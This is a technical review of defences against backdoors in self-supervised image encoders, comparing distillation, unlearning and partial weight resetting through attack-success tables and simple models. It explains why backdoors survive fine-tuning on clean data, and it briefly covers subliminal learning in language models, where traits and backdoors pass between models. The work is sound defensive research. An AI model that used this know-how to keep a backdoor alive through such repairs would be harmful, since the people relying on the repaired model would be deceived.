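The guarantee is also pessimistic because it assumes that the classifier stays fixed. A new classifier trained after the repair can in principle do at least as well as the old one, since the old weights are still a possible solution, and it may do much better. If unlearning has moved the clean features from 0, 1 and 2 to 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the cat-and-dog classifier above calls all three images dogs, but a new one can place its boundary at 2.75 and label them correctly. However, no classifier can separate images of different classes that have the same features.

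### Which teacher and which inputs?

The bound compares the student with the teacher rather than with the correct labels. If the teacher's features lead a classifier to mistake a horse for a deer, a student that matches them closely will cause the same mistake. Such errors are a risk because fine-tuning on a small clean set can itself damage an encoder. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the encoders it fine-tuned as teachers lost accuracy and kept the backdoor.

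The bound also applies only where the student's features are close to the teacher's. Training makes them close on the clean set, and the defence assumes they stay close on similar images. An older use of distillation shows how far that assumption is justified.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach an image classifier a new task when they no longer had the images from the old one. Before training, they ran the new task's images through the network and recorded its probabilities for the old classes. During training, one loss trained the network on the new labels, and another kept its old-class probabilities for each image close to the recorded ones. They noted that if these probabilities stay exactly the same on all relevant images, accuracy on the old task must also stay the same. This is the bound above with a distance of zero.

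The original network had an accuracy of about 57 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows its ImageNet accuracy after it learned each new task, with and without the matching loss.

| New task | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy, with matching |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Indoor scenes | 53.9% | 55.9% |
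| Bird species (CUB) | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 47.0% | 49.8% |

Matching prevented more than half of the loss in old-task accuracy when the matching images were photographs, but only about 28 per cent when they were handwritten digits. Li and Hoiem had expected this, because one can learn little from handwritten digits about how the network responds to photographs. They left open whether old-task accuracy can be provably bounded when the matching images come from a different distribution.

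They also tried holding the network's parameters, instead of its outputs, near their old values. Matching outputs worked better. They think this is because many small changes to parameters can add up to a large change in the output.

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test by replacing some of SSLDefender's clean CIFAR10 images with images from other datasets. Against BadEncoder, accuracy was 84.08 per cent with the original images, 80.59 with STL10, 75.17 with SVHN's house numbers and 73.47 with GTSRB's traffic signs. STL10 contains the same kinds of everyday object as CIFAR10. Across all four attacks they tried, the traffic signs lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 15.0 points, and STL10 by 3.5 to 7.8. The pattern resembles Li and Hoiem's, but the cause is less certain. If the defender also fine-tunes the teacher on the substitute images, the teacher may be worse before matching starts, and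 these figures don't separate that effect from poorer matching.

SSLDefender usually takes its clean set from the test set, so the student learns to match the teacher on images as similar as possible to those used to measure the student's accuracy. This should protect accuracy the most. A defender who downloads an encoder and collects their own photographs can't count on the same protection.

### Matching images or matching sets

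This argument assumes that the loss compares the student's and the teacher's features for the same image. The sliced Wasserstein distance in SSLDefender's published formula compares the two sets of features without pairing them by image. The student can therefore match the teacher's set while assigning features to the wrong clean images, as described earlier for triggered ones.

Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C the features 0, 1 and 2, and the student gives them 2, 0 and 1. The distance between the two sets of features is zero, but the squared differences for the three images are 4, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2. The cat-and-dog classifier labels A a dog and B a cat, so two of its three labels are wrong even though the clean-matching loss is zero. The bound fails because a small distance between the sets does not imply that the student's feature for any particular image is close to the teacher's.

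This is an analysis of the formula, and Zhang and colleagues do not report any such reassignment. Several things probably make it rare.

One obstacle to exchanging two images is that the student starts as a near copy of the teacher. Training would have to move the images through positions where the student's set no longer matches the teacher's. If A and B swap places by way of 0.5, the set is briefly 0.5, 0.5 and 2, at a distance of 0.41 from the teacher's. The clean-matching term penalises that move. The penalty is smaller when the two images are close together, but they then often belong to the same class, in which case the exchange does little harm.

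Training in batches also restores some of the pairing. Suppose the program computes the distance for two images at a time. For a batch of A and B, the teacher features are 0 and 1, the student features are 2 and 0, and the distance is 0.71. The other two batches have distances of 0.71 and 1. The reassignment therefore gives a distance of zero only when all the images involved are in the same batch. This safeguard is weaker in batches of 256, because one misplaced image hardly changes the set. In batches of one, the set distance and the image-by-image distance would be the same.

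The unlearning term disturbs both safeguards because it pushes the clean features away from where they started. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether images swap places as the features move. If whole classes swapped places, a classifier trained after the repair would learn the new arrangement and score as well as before, but one trained before the repair would fail. If individual images from different classes swapped places, both classifiers would lose accuracy.

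The formula is easy to change. If the program skips the sorting step and subtracts the projected values for the same image, the average over random directions is the mean squared distance divided by the number of dimensions. The bound would then apply directly, and the calculation would be slightly faster. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) compromises with a penalty that keeps retained features near the centre of their class. Images can move within a class but not easily between classes, although the method needs class labels or a substitute for them.

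### What happened when each term was removed

Zhang and colleagues tested the two terms separately on encoders they had trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR. They used SSL-Backdoor and BadEncoder, which were described earlier, and two other attacks, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder. PoisonedEncoder builds poisoned training images by combining target and reference pictures. CorruptEncoder arranges a reference object and the trigger in one image so that, when two random crops are taken, one is likely to contain the object and the other the trigger. Each table cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

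| Attack | No defence | Unlearning only | Clean matching only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 77.04 / 27.93 | 70.33 / 4.90 | 75.47 / 19.96 | 76.44 / 4.36 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 75.64 / 32.93 | 69.75 / 3.58 | 71.16 / 22.89 | 73.68 / 1.19 |
| CorruptEncoder | 78.40 / 36.58 | 68.63 / 7.27 | 74.24 / 29.62 | 72.10 / 0.54 |
| BadEncoder | 80.98 / 98.92 | 73.54 / 0.94 | 79.11 / 65.27 | 81.16 / 0.58 |

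With the unlearning term alone, accuracy fell by 5.9 to 9.8 points, which is a real loss but far from collapse. The student started as a working encoder, presumably far from one that gives a constant output, and it trained for a limited time at a low learning rate.

Adding the clean-matching term recovered all the lost accuracy for BadEncoder, about nine tenths of it for SSL-Backdoor and two thirds for PoisonedEncoder. For CorruptEncoder it recovered only about a third, leaving accuracy 6.3 points below the undefended encoder's. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.6 points for these encoders over five runs, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was larger when they trained the encoder with MoCo, where accuracy under CorruptEncoder fell from 74.76 to 64.36 per cent.

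A student trained with clean matching alone only learns to copy the teacher, so its accuracy should be close to the teacher's, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. For CorruptEncoder, the student's accuracy in the clean-matching column was 74.24 per cent, 4.2 points below the undefended encoder. Adding the unlearning term lowered accuracy by another 2.1 points. On this reading, about two thirds of the total loss arose because the teacher was less accurate than the undefended encoder, and closer matching could not have prevented it.

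For the other three attacks, accuracy was 1.0 to 2.5 points higher with both terms than with clean matching alone, which the bound doesn't predict. Training on images with patterns pasted over them may have acted as data augmentation, which often helps image models, but the differences are also about as large as the variation between runs.

As well as protecting accuracy, adding clean matching to unlearning lowered the attack success rate in all four cases, including from 7.27 to 0.54 per cent for CorruptEncoder. Holding the clean features still may give the triggered features a fixed target to move towards. A more accurate classifier also makes fewer random mistakes, some of which would have landed on the target class. Clean matching alone left the success rate high, for reasons related to what can be learned about the trigger from the teacher's clean outputs.

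### When matching is not enough

A small matching loss protects accuracy, but training does not always reach one, because the other loss term may be too strong. *CURE* (Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from face recognition, where a person may ask a company to remove their photographs from a trained model.

The encoder had been trained on about 490,000 photographs of 10,572 people, and the goal was to make it forget 1,222 of those people. The student started as a copy of the teacher. Three loss terms pushed the features of the forgotten faces away from their old values, and three others kept the features of the remaining faces close to the teacher's, image by image and without labels. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 80.85 to 6.91 per cent, as intended, but accuracy on everyone else also fell, from 87.12 to 47.34 per cent.

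The balance between the terms strongly affected the results. When Shivam and colleagues kept only the squared distance to the teacher's features as protection, accuracy on the remaining people dropped to zero. When they kept all the protection terms but only the forgetting term that assigned forgotten faces to distant clusters, accuracy on the remaining people was 84.60 per cent, but the encoder still recognised 73.42 per cent of the faces it should have forgotten.

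The features were less damaged than the 47.34 per cent suggests. On LFW, a separate test of whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy fell only from 98.03 to 97.05 per cent. The bound may explain the difference. Among more than 9,000 people, the leading candidate is probably only slightly ahead of the next, so a small movement of the features can change the answer. It usually takes a larger movement to change a yes-or-no decision about two faces. If so, the same repaired encoder could stay accurate on a task with ten classes but perform poorly on one with thousands.

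Removing a backdoor should be easier than removing faces. To forget a face, the network has to move it away from features it still uses to represent similar faces, so the two parts of the loss conflict directly. With a backdoor, the network has to give a triggered photograph of a cat the same features it already gives the clean one. Both of SSLDefender's loss terms can therefore reach zero together, at least when the teacher's clean features are sound and the network can tell the trigger from the rest of the image.

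Removing unwanted behaviour seems to damage wanted behaviour more when the two share more internal features. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text but varied how strongly training separated biology from other subjects, then made each model forget biology with three standard methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much of their other knowledge as the least separated model under two of the methods. Under the third, the least separated model lost only 1.3 times as much as the best separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models.

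Backdoors in image models appear to be fairly separable. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) isolated and removed the backdoor's influence in CLIP models and kept 96 per cent of the clean accuracy on average, although they needed to know the attack. By the same measure, SSLDefender, which had to recover the trigger itself, kept 92 to 100 per cent in the four cases above. The encoders and attacks are different, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods.

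## Why does matching on clean inputs not remove the backdoor by itself?

The clean-matching term compares the student with the teacher only on clean images. Two students that produce the same features for every clean image therefore have the same clean-matching loss, even if one ignores the trigger and the other gives every triggered image the features of the target class. Training on this term alone can weaken a backdoor only if an update that improves the match on clean images also happens to change the student's response to the trigger.

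### Why a poisoned student barely changes

A model with two weights shows the problem. Let the encoder's output be

$$f = w\,c + v\,t$$

where c is the image's ordinary content and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. A backdoor is a large v, say 5. If the teacher has weights w_T and v_T, the squared error on a clean image has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2c^2(w - w_T), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0$$

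Gradient descent brings w to w_T but leaves v at 5, no matter how long it runs or what the teacher's v is. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, would reduce v only slowly. 1,000 updates of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005 would shrink v by about half a per cent.

Matching the teacher on clean images can't change a ReLU neuron that is active only when the trigger is present. Gradient descent changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its output, and this neuron's output is zero on clean images. Its incoming weights also get no updates while it is inactive. Most backdoors probably share some neurons with clean features, so some updates do reach them.

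Matching on clean inputs produces only small updates, because a poisoned student already nearly agrees with its teacher on those inputs. BadEncoder's utility goal keeps the poisoned encoder's features on clean inputs close to the original encoder's, so the loss would start small even if the defender used the original clean encoder as the teacher. If the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned encoder, the two nearly agree regardless of the attack, because the teacher started as a copy of the student.

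This explains why matching on clean inputs alone left BadEncoder with an ASR of 65.27 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' test. ASR still fell by about a third, presumably because fine-tuning had slightly changed the teacher's features on clean inputs and the student's weights had to change to match them.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the teacher's ASR, so the remaining 65.27 per cent has two possible explanations. The teacher may have kept much of the backdoor, in which case even a perfect copy would have the same fault. Or the teacher may have been much cleaner, and the student may have matched it on clean images without copying its response to the trigger.

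### Starting from random weights

A student with random weights starts without the backdoor. In the two-weight model, v starts near zero and stays there during training on clean images. The table gives the final v for each combination of student and teacher.

| Student's starting weights | Clean teacher (v = 0) | Poisoned teacher (v = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder | 5 | 5 |
| Random | about 0 | about 0 |

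The teacher makes no difference to v because the loss depends on the teacher only through its outputs on clean images. If a clean teacher and a poisoned one have identical outputs on those images, they produce the same student at every update. The teacher still determines w, and therefore the student's accuracy. In practice, teachers also differ on clean images, so the choice of teacher does affect the backdoor, but a cleaner teacher can't compensate for starting weights that training on clean images barely changes.

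Han and colleagues' MIMIC, a 2024 repair method for encoders, uses the poisoned encoder as the teacher and trains a student of the same design from random weights. They argue that malicious neurons stay dormant on clean images, so the student should learn only the teacher's useful behaviour from its clean outputs. If the student starts out poisoned instead, its own malicious neurons stay dormant during training on clean images, which protects the backdoor.

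The drawback is that the student has to learn everything again from the clean set, which may be only a twentieth of the size of the original training set. The teacher supplies a whole feature vector as the target for each image, but the student still has to generalise from those few images to all others. In their separate comparison of distillation designs, Han and colleagues expect an untrained student to have a low ASR but lose substantial accuracy. They propose a "warm-up", in which the defender trains a new encoder on the clean set before distilling into it. This gives the student some useful features without using any of the poisoned weights.

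### Resetting part of the network

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, took a middle course with supervised classifiers. The suspicious classifier is the teacher. The student is a copy in which the defender has replaced some of the weights with random ones. The two networks then process the same unlabelled images, and training brings the student's class probabilities towards the teacher's. For each layer l, the starting weights are

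$$W_l^{\text{student}} = (1 - m_l)\odot W_l^{\text{teacher}} + m_l \odot W_l^{\text{random}}$$

The mask m_l has a 1 for each weight to replace and a 0 for each weight to keep. The defender sets the proportion to replace in each layer, and the program chooses the positions at random. Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network with a convolution layer, eight blocks and a final classification layer. They replaced 1 per cent of the weights in the first layer and the first two blocks, then 3, 9 and 27 per cent in the next three pairs of blocks, and 10 per cent in the final layer. That comes to about 20 per cent of the network.

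They based the rule on plots of the features after resetting different parts of the network. Resetting shallow layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges, scattered the clean images of each class. Resetting deep layers left the clean classes fairly compact and partly broke up the cluster of triggered images. They then used CIFAR10 to compare three ways of distributing the same overall amount of resetting, averaging the results over six attacks.

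| Where the defender resets most | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 3.74% | 91.59% |
| Equal proportion in every layer | 3.87% | 91.39% |
| Shallow layers | 2.11% | 86.30% |

The rule was hardly better than using an equal proportion in every layer. Its main benefit was avoiding the 5-point accuracy loss that came from concentrating on shallow layers.

A student that starts as an exact copy of the teacher gives the same probabilities on every image, so the loss is zero and there is essentially nothing to train. The backdoor should therefore remain, though Pang and colleagues report no run without resetting that would confirm this. Resetting damages both the clean behaviour and the backdoor, and distillation on clean images then repairs mainly the clean behaviour.

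The method worked well in most tests. With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR10 images, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.18 to 3.74 per cent and accuracy from 92.74 to 91.59. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, ASR fell from 97.48 to 0.54 per cent and accuracy from 97.91 to 97.05. Each of these results averages 14 poisoned classifiers per attack. In a smaller test with ten ImageNet classes and four attacks, ASR fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and accuracy rose slightly.

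Neural Attention Distillation, which was run for comparison, starts the student as the intact poisoned classifier. It left an average attack success rate of 11.26 per cent on CIFAR10 and 31.83 per cent on GTSRB, even though it had labels. It also uses a fine-tuned teacher and a different loss, so the starting weights may not account for the whole difference.

Later work on encoders has used both approaches. MIMIC replaces all the student's weights, while SSLDefender keeps them all and adds the unlearning term because matching on clean inputs does not correct the backdoor by itself.

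### Do clean inputs carry only clean knowledge?

Pang and colleagues' method relies on clean images not activating the backdoor in the teacher. Some of their results suggest this isn't always true.

WaNet, one of the six attacks, slightly warps the whole image as its trigger. Doubling the clean set from 2,500 to 5,000 CIFAR10 images raised WaNet's ASR after the repair from 9.86 to 16.67 per cent. Giving the student only the teacher's top class for each image, instead of all its probabilities, lowered the ASR to 3.16 per cent. Both results would make sense if the network processes some ordinary images as if they were slightly warped and the teacher's probabilities for them lean towards the target class. The ASRs of the other five attacks changed much less in these two tests.

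The choice of images made a larger difference. Using traffic signs to repair CIFAR10 classifiers left WaNet with an ASR of 83.89 per cent. Using Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, left an ASR of 61.75 per cent for Blended, an attack whose trigger is faint random noise. Pang and colleagues suspect that such images contain shapes or noise that resemble the triggers, which a defender can't check without knowing the trigger.

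Heavy poisoning may also affect the teacher's outputs on images that look nothing like the trigger. In the BadNets attack, which pastes a small checkerboard onto images, ASR after the repair rose from 3.0 to 19.3 per cent when the attacker poisoned 20 per cent of the training data instead of 10 per cent. Pang and colleagues suggest that the more heavily poisoned teacher is biased towards the target class in general, and that the student inherits this bias. The poisoned classifier's clean accuracy also fell, from 92.8 to 88.6 per cent, so the extra poisoning had changed its behaviour on clean images.

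### Subliminal learning

Research on language models suggests that a student can acquire a teacher's behaviour even from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a language model prompted to love owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the same model trains only on these numbers. The second copy then names owls as its favourite animal more often.

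Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. Their explanation concerns the shared starting weights. Call these θ₀ and let d be the small change that turned them into the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

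$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J d\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step that lowered some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same. This guarantee applies only to one small step from shared weights, not to a long training run.

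Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small image classifier by repeating an MNIST handwritten-digit experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on digits using only the first ten outputs. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.

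The student never trained on digits, but it classified an average of 55.28 per cent of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that would improve digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent. The matching loss changed in almost the same way in both cases, so a defender could not use it to tell whether the student had acquired the hidden ability. The removed part was also tiny, as the average cosine similarity between the matching gradient and the digit-recognition gradient was only 0.0075.

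Whether the starting weights must be identical is less certain. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call a shared start a strict prerequisite in the MNIST experiment. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer without it in small language models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. Those students' median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and training data order, the share was 19 per cent and the median gain was 0.8 points.

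The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no effect in three language models when training updated all the weights, and none with plain SGD. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model with both settings, although plain SGD needed a much higher learning rate. This disagreement is relevant to encoder repair because SSLDefender uses SGD.

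The evidence on images is still indirect. Amjith and colleagues trained students on number sequences using a model that processes both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the concept in the teacher's prompt. For animals and colours, they moved on average 5.44 per cent of the distance between images of that concept and images of similar concepts. However, training changed only the language part of the model, not its vision encoder. Amjith and colleagues also mention earlier work in which backdoors passed between language models in this way.

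None of these experiments tests a backdoor in a self-supervised image encoder, so what they imply for encoder repair is an inference. A student that starts from random weights doesn't share the poisoned teacher's starting point, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that any subliminal transfer to it would be weak, though perhaps not zero. Pang and colleagues' students are an intermediate case because they keep about 80 per cent of the teacher's weights, and most of them still ended with a low attack success rate.

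SSLDefender's student and teacher share a starting point, and d is the change fine-tuning made to the teacher. If fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, subliminal learning would help the defence by moving the student in the same direction, which may partly explain why clean matching lowered BadEncoder's ASR at all. But subliminal learning gives no reason to expect the student to be cleaner than its teacher.

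The formula also implies that the student doesn't change if d leaves the outputs on clean images unchanged, because Jd is then zero. Even when Jd isn't zero, the guarantee applies to the change as a whole, not to each part of it. In the two-weight model, a teacher that differs from the student by 0.1 in w and 5 in v will move the student's w but leave v unchanged. A backdoor can transfer through clean images only if it shares weights with clean behaviour, and it is unknown how much sharing is enough in an image encoder.

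The riskiest arrangement would be a student that starts as the original clean encoder and learns from a poisoned version of it. The two networks would share their starting weights, and d would include the backdoor. The attacker in BadEncoder may repost an altered copy of a published encoder, and a company that already uses the original might distil the copy into it, hoping for better features. Someone repairing an encoder would have no reason to use this arrangement, since they would already have a clean one.

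## Which teacher, student and loss work best?

A defender who repairs an encoder by distillation has to choose a teacher, the student's starting weights and a loss. In their 2024 study of distillation, Han and colleagues compared four teachers, three students and six losses. They recommend a fine-tuned teacher, a student first trained on the clean set, and a loss that compares where in an image the teacher and student are active. Their results give good reason not to start the student from the poisoned encoder's weights, but several other choices made little difference.

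### The tests

Han and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR10 with SimCLR for 300 epochs and poisoned them with BadEncoder or SSL-Backdoor. The defender had 2,500 clean images, 5 per cent of the training set, and usually ran distillation for 500 epochs. After each repair, the researchers trained classifiers on the encoder's features to recognise traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (STL10). The figures below are averages over these three tasks unless stated otherwise.

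For BadEncoder, the accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) before any defence match Jia and colleagues' published figures to two decimal places on all three tasks. Their clean encoder, whose ASR averaged 16.9 per cent, is therefore a reasonable baseline.

To rank the options, Han and colleagues combine the two measurements, as fractions, into a balanced score:

$$\mathrm{BS} = 0.5\,\mathrm{ACC} + 0.5\,\log_2(2 - \mathrm{ASR})$$

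A perfect repair scores 1. When ASR is close to zero, one point of accuracy changes the score as much as about 1.4 points of ASR. Someone who worries more about an attack than about a few extra errors might rank the repairs differently.

### Four teachers

All four teachers are altered copies of the poisoned encoder.

- **Fine-tuning** trains the encoder further on the clean set.
- **Fine-pruning** deletes some neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. Li and colleagues describe the deleted neurons as the less informative ones. Han and colleagues write that the method deletes the most active ones, which may be a slip.
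- **Adversarial neuron perturbation (ANP)** disturbs neurons in ways that raise the contrastive loss and deletes the ones that prove fragile, on the theory that backdoor neurons are the easiest to upset.
- **Model orthogonalisation (MOTH)** recovers a trigger pattern by making the features of different images alike, then trains the encoder to ignore that pattern.

The table gives the results of using each teacher directly, with no student.

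| Teacher | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.92% | 99.17% | 72.83% | 62.01% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.03% | 21.60% | 69.81% | 13.91% |
| Fine-pruning | 64.09% | 24.51% | 68.81% | 17.53% |
| ANP | 60.70% | 29.42% | 62.25% | 10.80% |
| MOTH | 59.56% | 34.35% | 61.05% | 32.57% |

The paper lists fine-pruning's average attack success rate against BadEncoder as 29.51 per cent, but the results for the three tasks average 24.51 per cent. With the corrected average, fine-pruning is closer to fine-tuning than it appears in the paper.

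Fine-tuning kept the most accuracy against both attacks and had the lowest ASR against BadEncoder. ANP had a lower ASR against SSL-Backdoor but lost 7.6 points more accuracy than fine-tuning. Against BadEncoder, ANP lost 27 points on traffic signs but almost nothing on house numbers, so a different mix of tasks could have changed its rank.

MOTH is close to SSLDefender without the clean-matching term. Its accuracy on traffic signs fell from 82.27 to 52.97 per cent against BadEncoder, which looks like over-forgetting. Han and colleagues think fine-pruning, ANP and MOTH perform poorly because they were developed for supervised classifiers.

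In the later paper that introduced MIMIC, Han and colleagues add two reasons why patterns recovered in this way do not remove a backdoor. Similarity between features is a poorer guide to the trigger than a class label, and the search runs only once, against a frozen encoder. These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because SSLDefender also relies on similarity and searches a frozen encoder, yet Zhang and colleagues report ASRs below 5 per cent for it in their CIFAR10 tests with SimCLR.

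### Three students

The student can start from the poisoned encoder, from random weights, or from a warm-up on the clean set. The next table gives the results for all three with the fine-tuned teacher and repeats the teacher's own results for comparison.

| Encoder | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned teacher | 68.03% | 21.60% | 69.81% | 13.91% |
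| Student, poisoned start | 69.54% | 27.50% | 70.68% | 9.32% |
| Student, random start | 70.22% | 17.48% | 69.50% | 5.89% |
| Student, warm-up | 68.81% | 15.27% | 70.20% | 8.87% |

Against BadEncoder, the student that started out poisoned had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than its teacher on all three tasks. This would be expected if matching the teacher on clean images barely changes the neurons that respond to the trigger. The size of the gap is less certain because most of it comes from SVHN, where the ASR was 51.71 per cent for the student and 37.06 per cent for the teacher. On the other two tasks, the student's ASR was only 1.2 and 1.9 points higher.

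SVHN results were also unstable. When Han and colleagues varied distillation from 100 to 1,000 epochs, the ASR on SVHN ranged from 22.86 to 41.01 per cent. A difference that large shifts a three-task average by 6 points, about the gap between this student and its teacher.

With supervised classifiers, Li and colleagues found the opposite. Averaged over six attacks, the ASR was 37.36 per cent after fine-tuning alone and 7.22 per cent after distilling the fine-tuned network into the poisoned one. Their result may differ partly because the student also trained on correct labels during distillation, but the networks and attacks were different too.

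### When the teacher is good enough

Distillation into the poisoned encoder raised accuracy against BadEncoder by 1.5 points, but it also raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 5.9 points. On those figures, most defenders would do better to stop after fine-tuning and deploy the teacher.

Distillation helped more when the teacher was worse. Against BadEncoder, the fine-pruned teacher had an accuracy of 64.09 per cent and an ASR of 24.51 per cent, while a student that started poisoned reached 68.19 and 19.67 per cent. With the MOTH teacher, the same kind of student was 4 points more accurate than its teacher and had about half the ASR. Against SSL-Backdoor, this kind of student had an ASR 4.6 points lower than the fine-tuned teacher's and slightly higher accuracy.

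The evidence for distillation is stronger when the student starts without the backdoor. With the fine-tuned teacher, both the randomly initialised and the warmed-up students had a lower average ASR than the teacher against both attacks, and their average accuracy was at most 0.3 points lower. The trade-off can be worse on a single task. On traffic signs poisoned with BadEncoder, accuracy fell from 78.25 per cent for the teacher to 75.36 for the warmed-up student, while ASR fell from 5.23 to 5.06 per cent. Someone who only wanted to recognise traffic signs would lose almost 3 points of accuracy for very little reduction in ASR.

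On STL10, the same student cut the ASR from 22.51 to 12.23 per cent, close to the clean encoder's 10.38, and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Since a defender usually can't check the ASR for each task, a student with clean starting weights is the safer default unless the accuracy requirement is very strict.

### Is the warm-up worth the trouble?

Han and colleagues prefer the warm-up to a random start, but this is hard to justify with the fine-tuned teacher, which they also recommend, because the two starts gave similar results. Averaged over both attacks, the random start had 69.9 per cent accuracy and an ASR of 11.7, and the warm-up had 69.5 and 12.1. The balanced scores for the two attacks were also close, at 0.78 and 0.83 for the random start and 0.79 and 0.82 for the warm-up.

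The evidence for the warm-up comes from results with the other teachers. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ASR, in per cent, averaged over both attacks and all three tasks from Han and colleagues' individual results.

| Teacher | Teacher alone | Poisoned start | Random start | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.9 / 17.8 | 70.1 / 18.4 | 69.9 / 11.7 | 69.5 / 12.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 66.5 / 21.0 | 69.5 / 15.8 | 63.7 / 11.5 | 69.8 / 10.5 |
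| ANP | 61.5 / 20.1 | 68.9 / 20.4 | 65.1 / 12.8 | 69.5 / 16.9 |
| MOTH | 60.3 / 33.5 | 64.0 / 23.3 | 54.7 / 15.1 | 65.4 / 13.2 |

Students that started from random weights sometimes failed badly on traffic signs when the teacher was poor. Against BadEncoder, their accuracy was 32.68 per cent with the fine-pruned teacher and 19.46 per cent with the MOTH teacher. With a warm-up, it was 70.64 and 55.62 per cent. A warmed-up student has already learned some features from the images, so it depends less on the teacher. A defender who can't tell whether the teacher is good therefore has a reason to warm up the student first.

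The paper understates the advantage of a warm-up over a random start. It reports an average accuracy loss of 6.05 points for random starts and 5.82 for warm-ups, and concludes that warm-ups are ahead by at most 0.23 points. But the individual results for random starts average a loss of 11.05 points. The 6.05 is presumably a misprint that carried over into the conclusion, and the real advantage is about 5.2 points.

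The best combination in the table is a fine-pruned teacher with a warmed-up student, but Han and colleagues recommend a different one. They chose the teacher by its own performance before looking at what students learned from it. The combination's advantage, however, depends on one result already in doubt, the ASR of 1.81 per cent on STL10. Other warmed-up students scored between 10.83 and 13.61 per cent on the same task against the same attack. If the true figure were about 12 per cent, the combination's average would rise to about 12 per cent and the two teachers would be level.

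Some other entries are also suspicious. In three cases, two different BadEncoder repairs have exactly the same accuracy and the same ASR:

- On GTSRB, 75.36 and 5.06 per cent appear for the warm-up with a fine-tuned teacher and for the poisoned start with a fine-pruned one.
- On GTSRB, 70.64 and 5.63 appear for the warm-up with a fine-pruned teacher and for the random start with a fine-tuned one.
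- On SVHN, 71.01 and 27.17 appear for both the poisoned and the random start with MOTH.

GTSRB and SVHN have thousands of test images, so separate training runs are very unlikely to agree this closely even once. Someone probably copied results into the wrong cells. The broad pattern doesn't depend on these entries, since the poisoned start also has the highest ASR on STL10 with every teacher against BadEncoder. But a difference of a point or two between the random start and the warm-up is weak evidence that one is better.

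### What attention matching compares

Han and colleagues kept the fine-tuned teacher and the warmed-up student when they compared six losses. FitNets and CC compare the encoders' final features. SP and KD work layer by layer. AFD and ATD use attention, which here means a map of where in the image a layer is most active.

ATD is the loss they recommend, and they take it from Neural Attention Distillation. A layer of an image network produces one grid of activations for each of its C channels. In the version that Li and colleagues used in their main experiments, the program squares the activations and adds them up over the channels, which leaves a single grid:

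$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

It then divides each map by its overall length and measures the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \left\lVert \frac{A(F_T)}{\lVert A(F_T)\rVert_2} - \frac{A(F_S)}{\lVert A(F_S)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

The total loss adds these distances over several layers.

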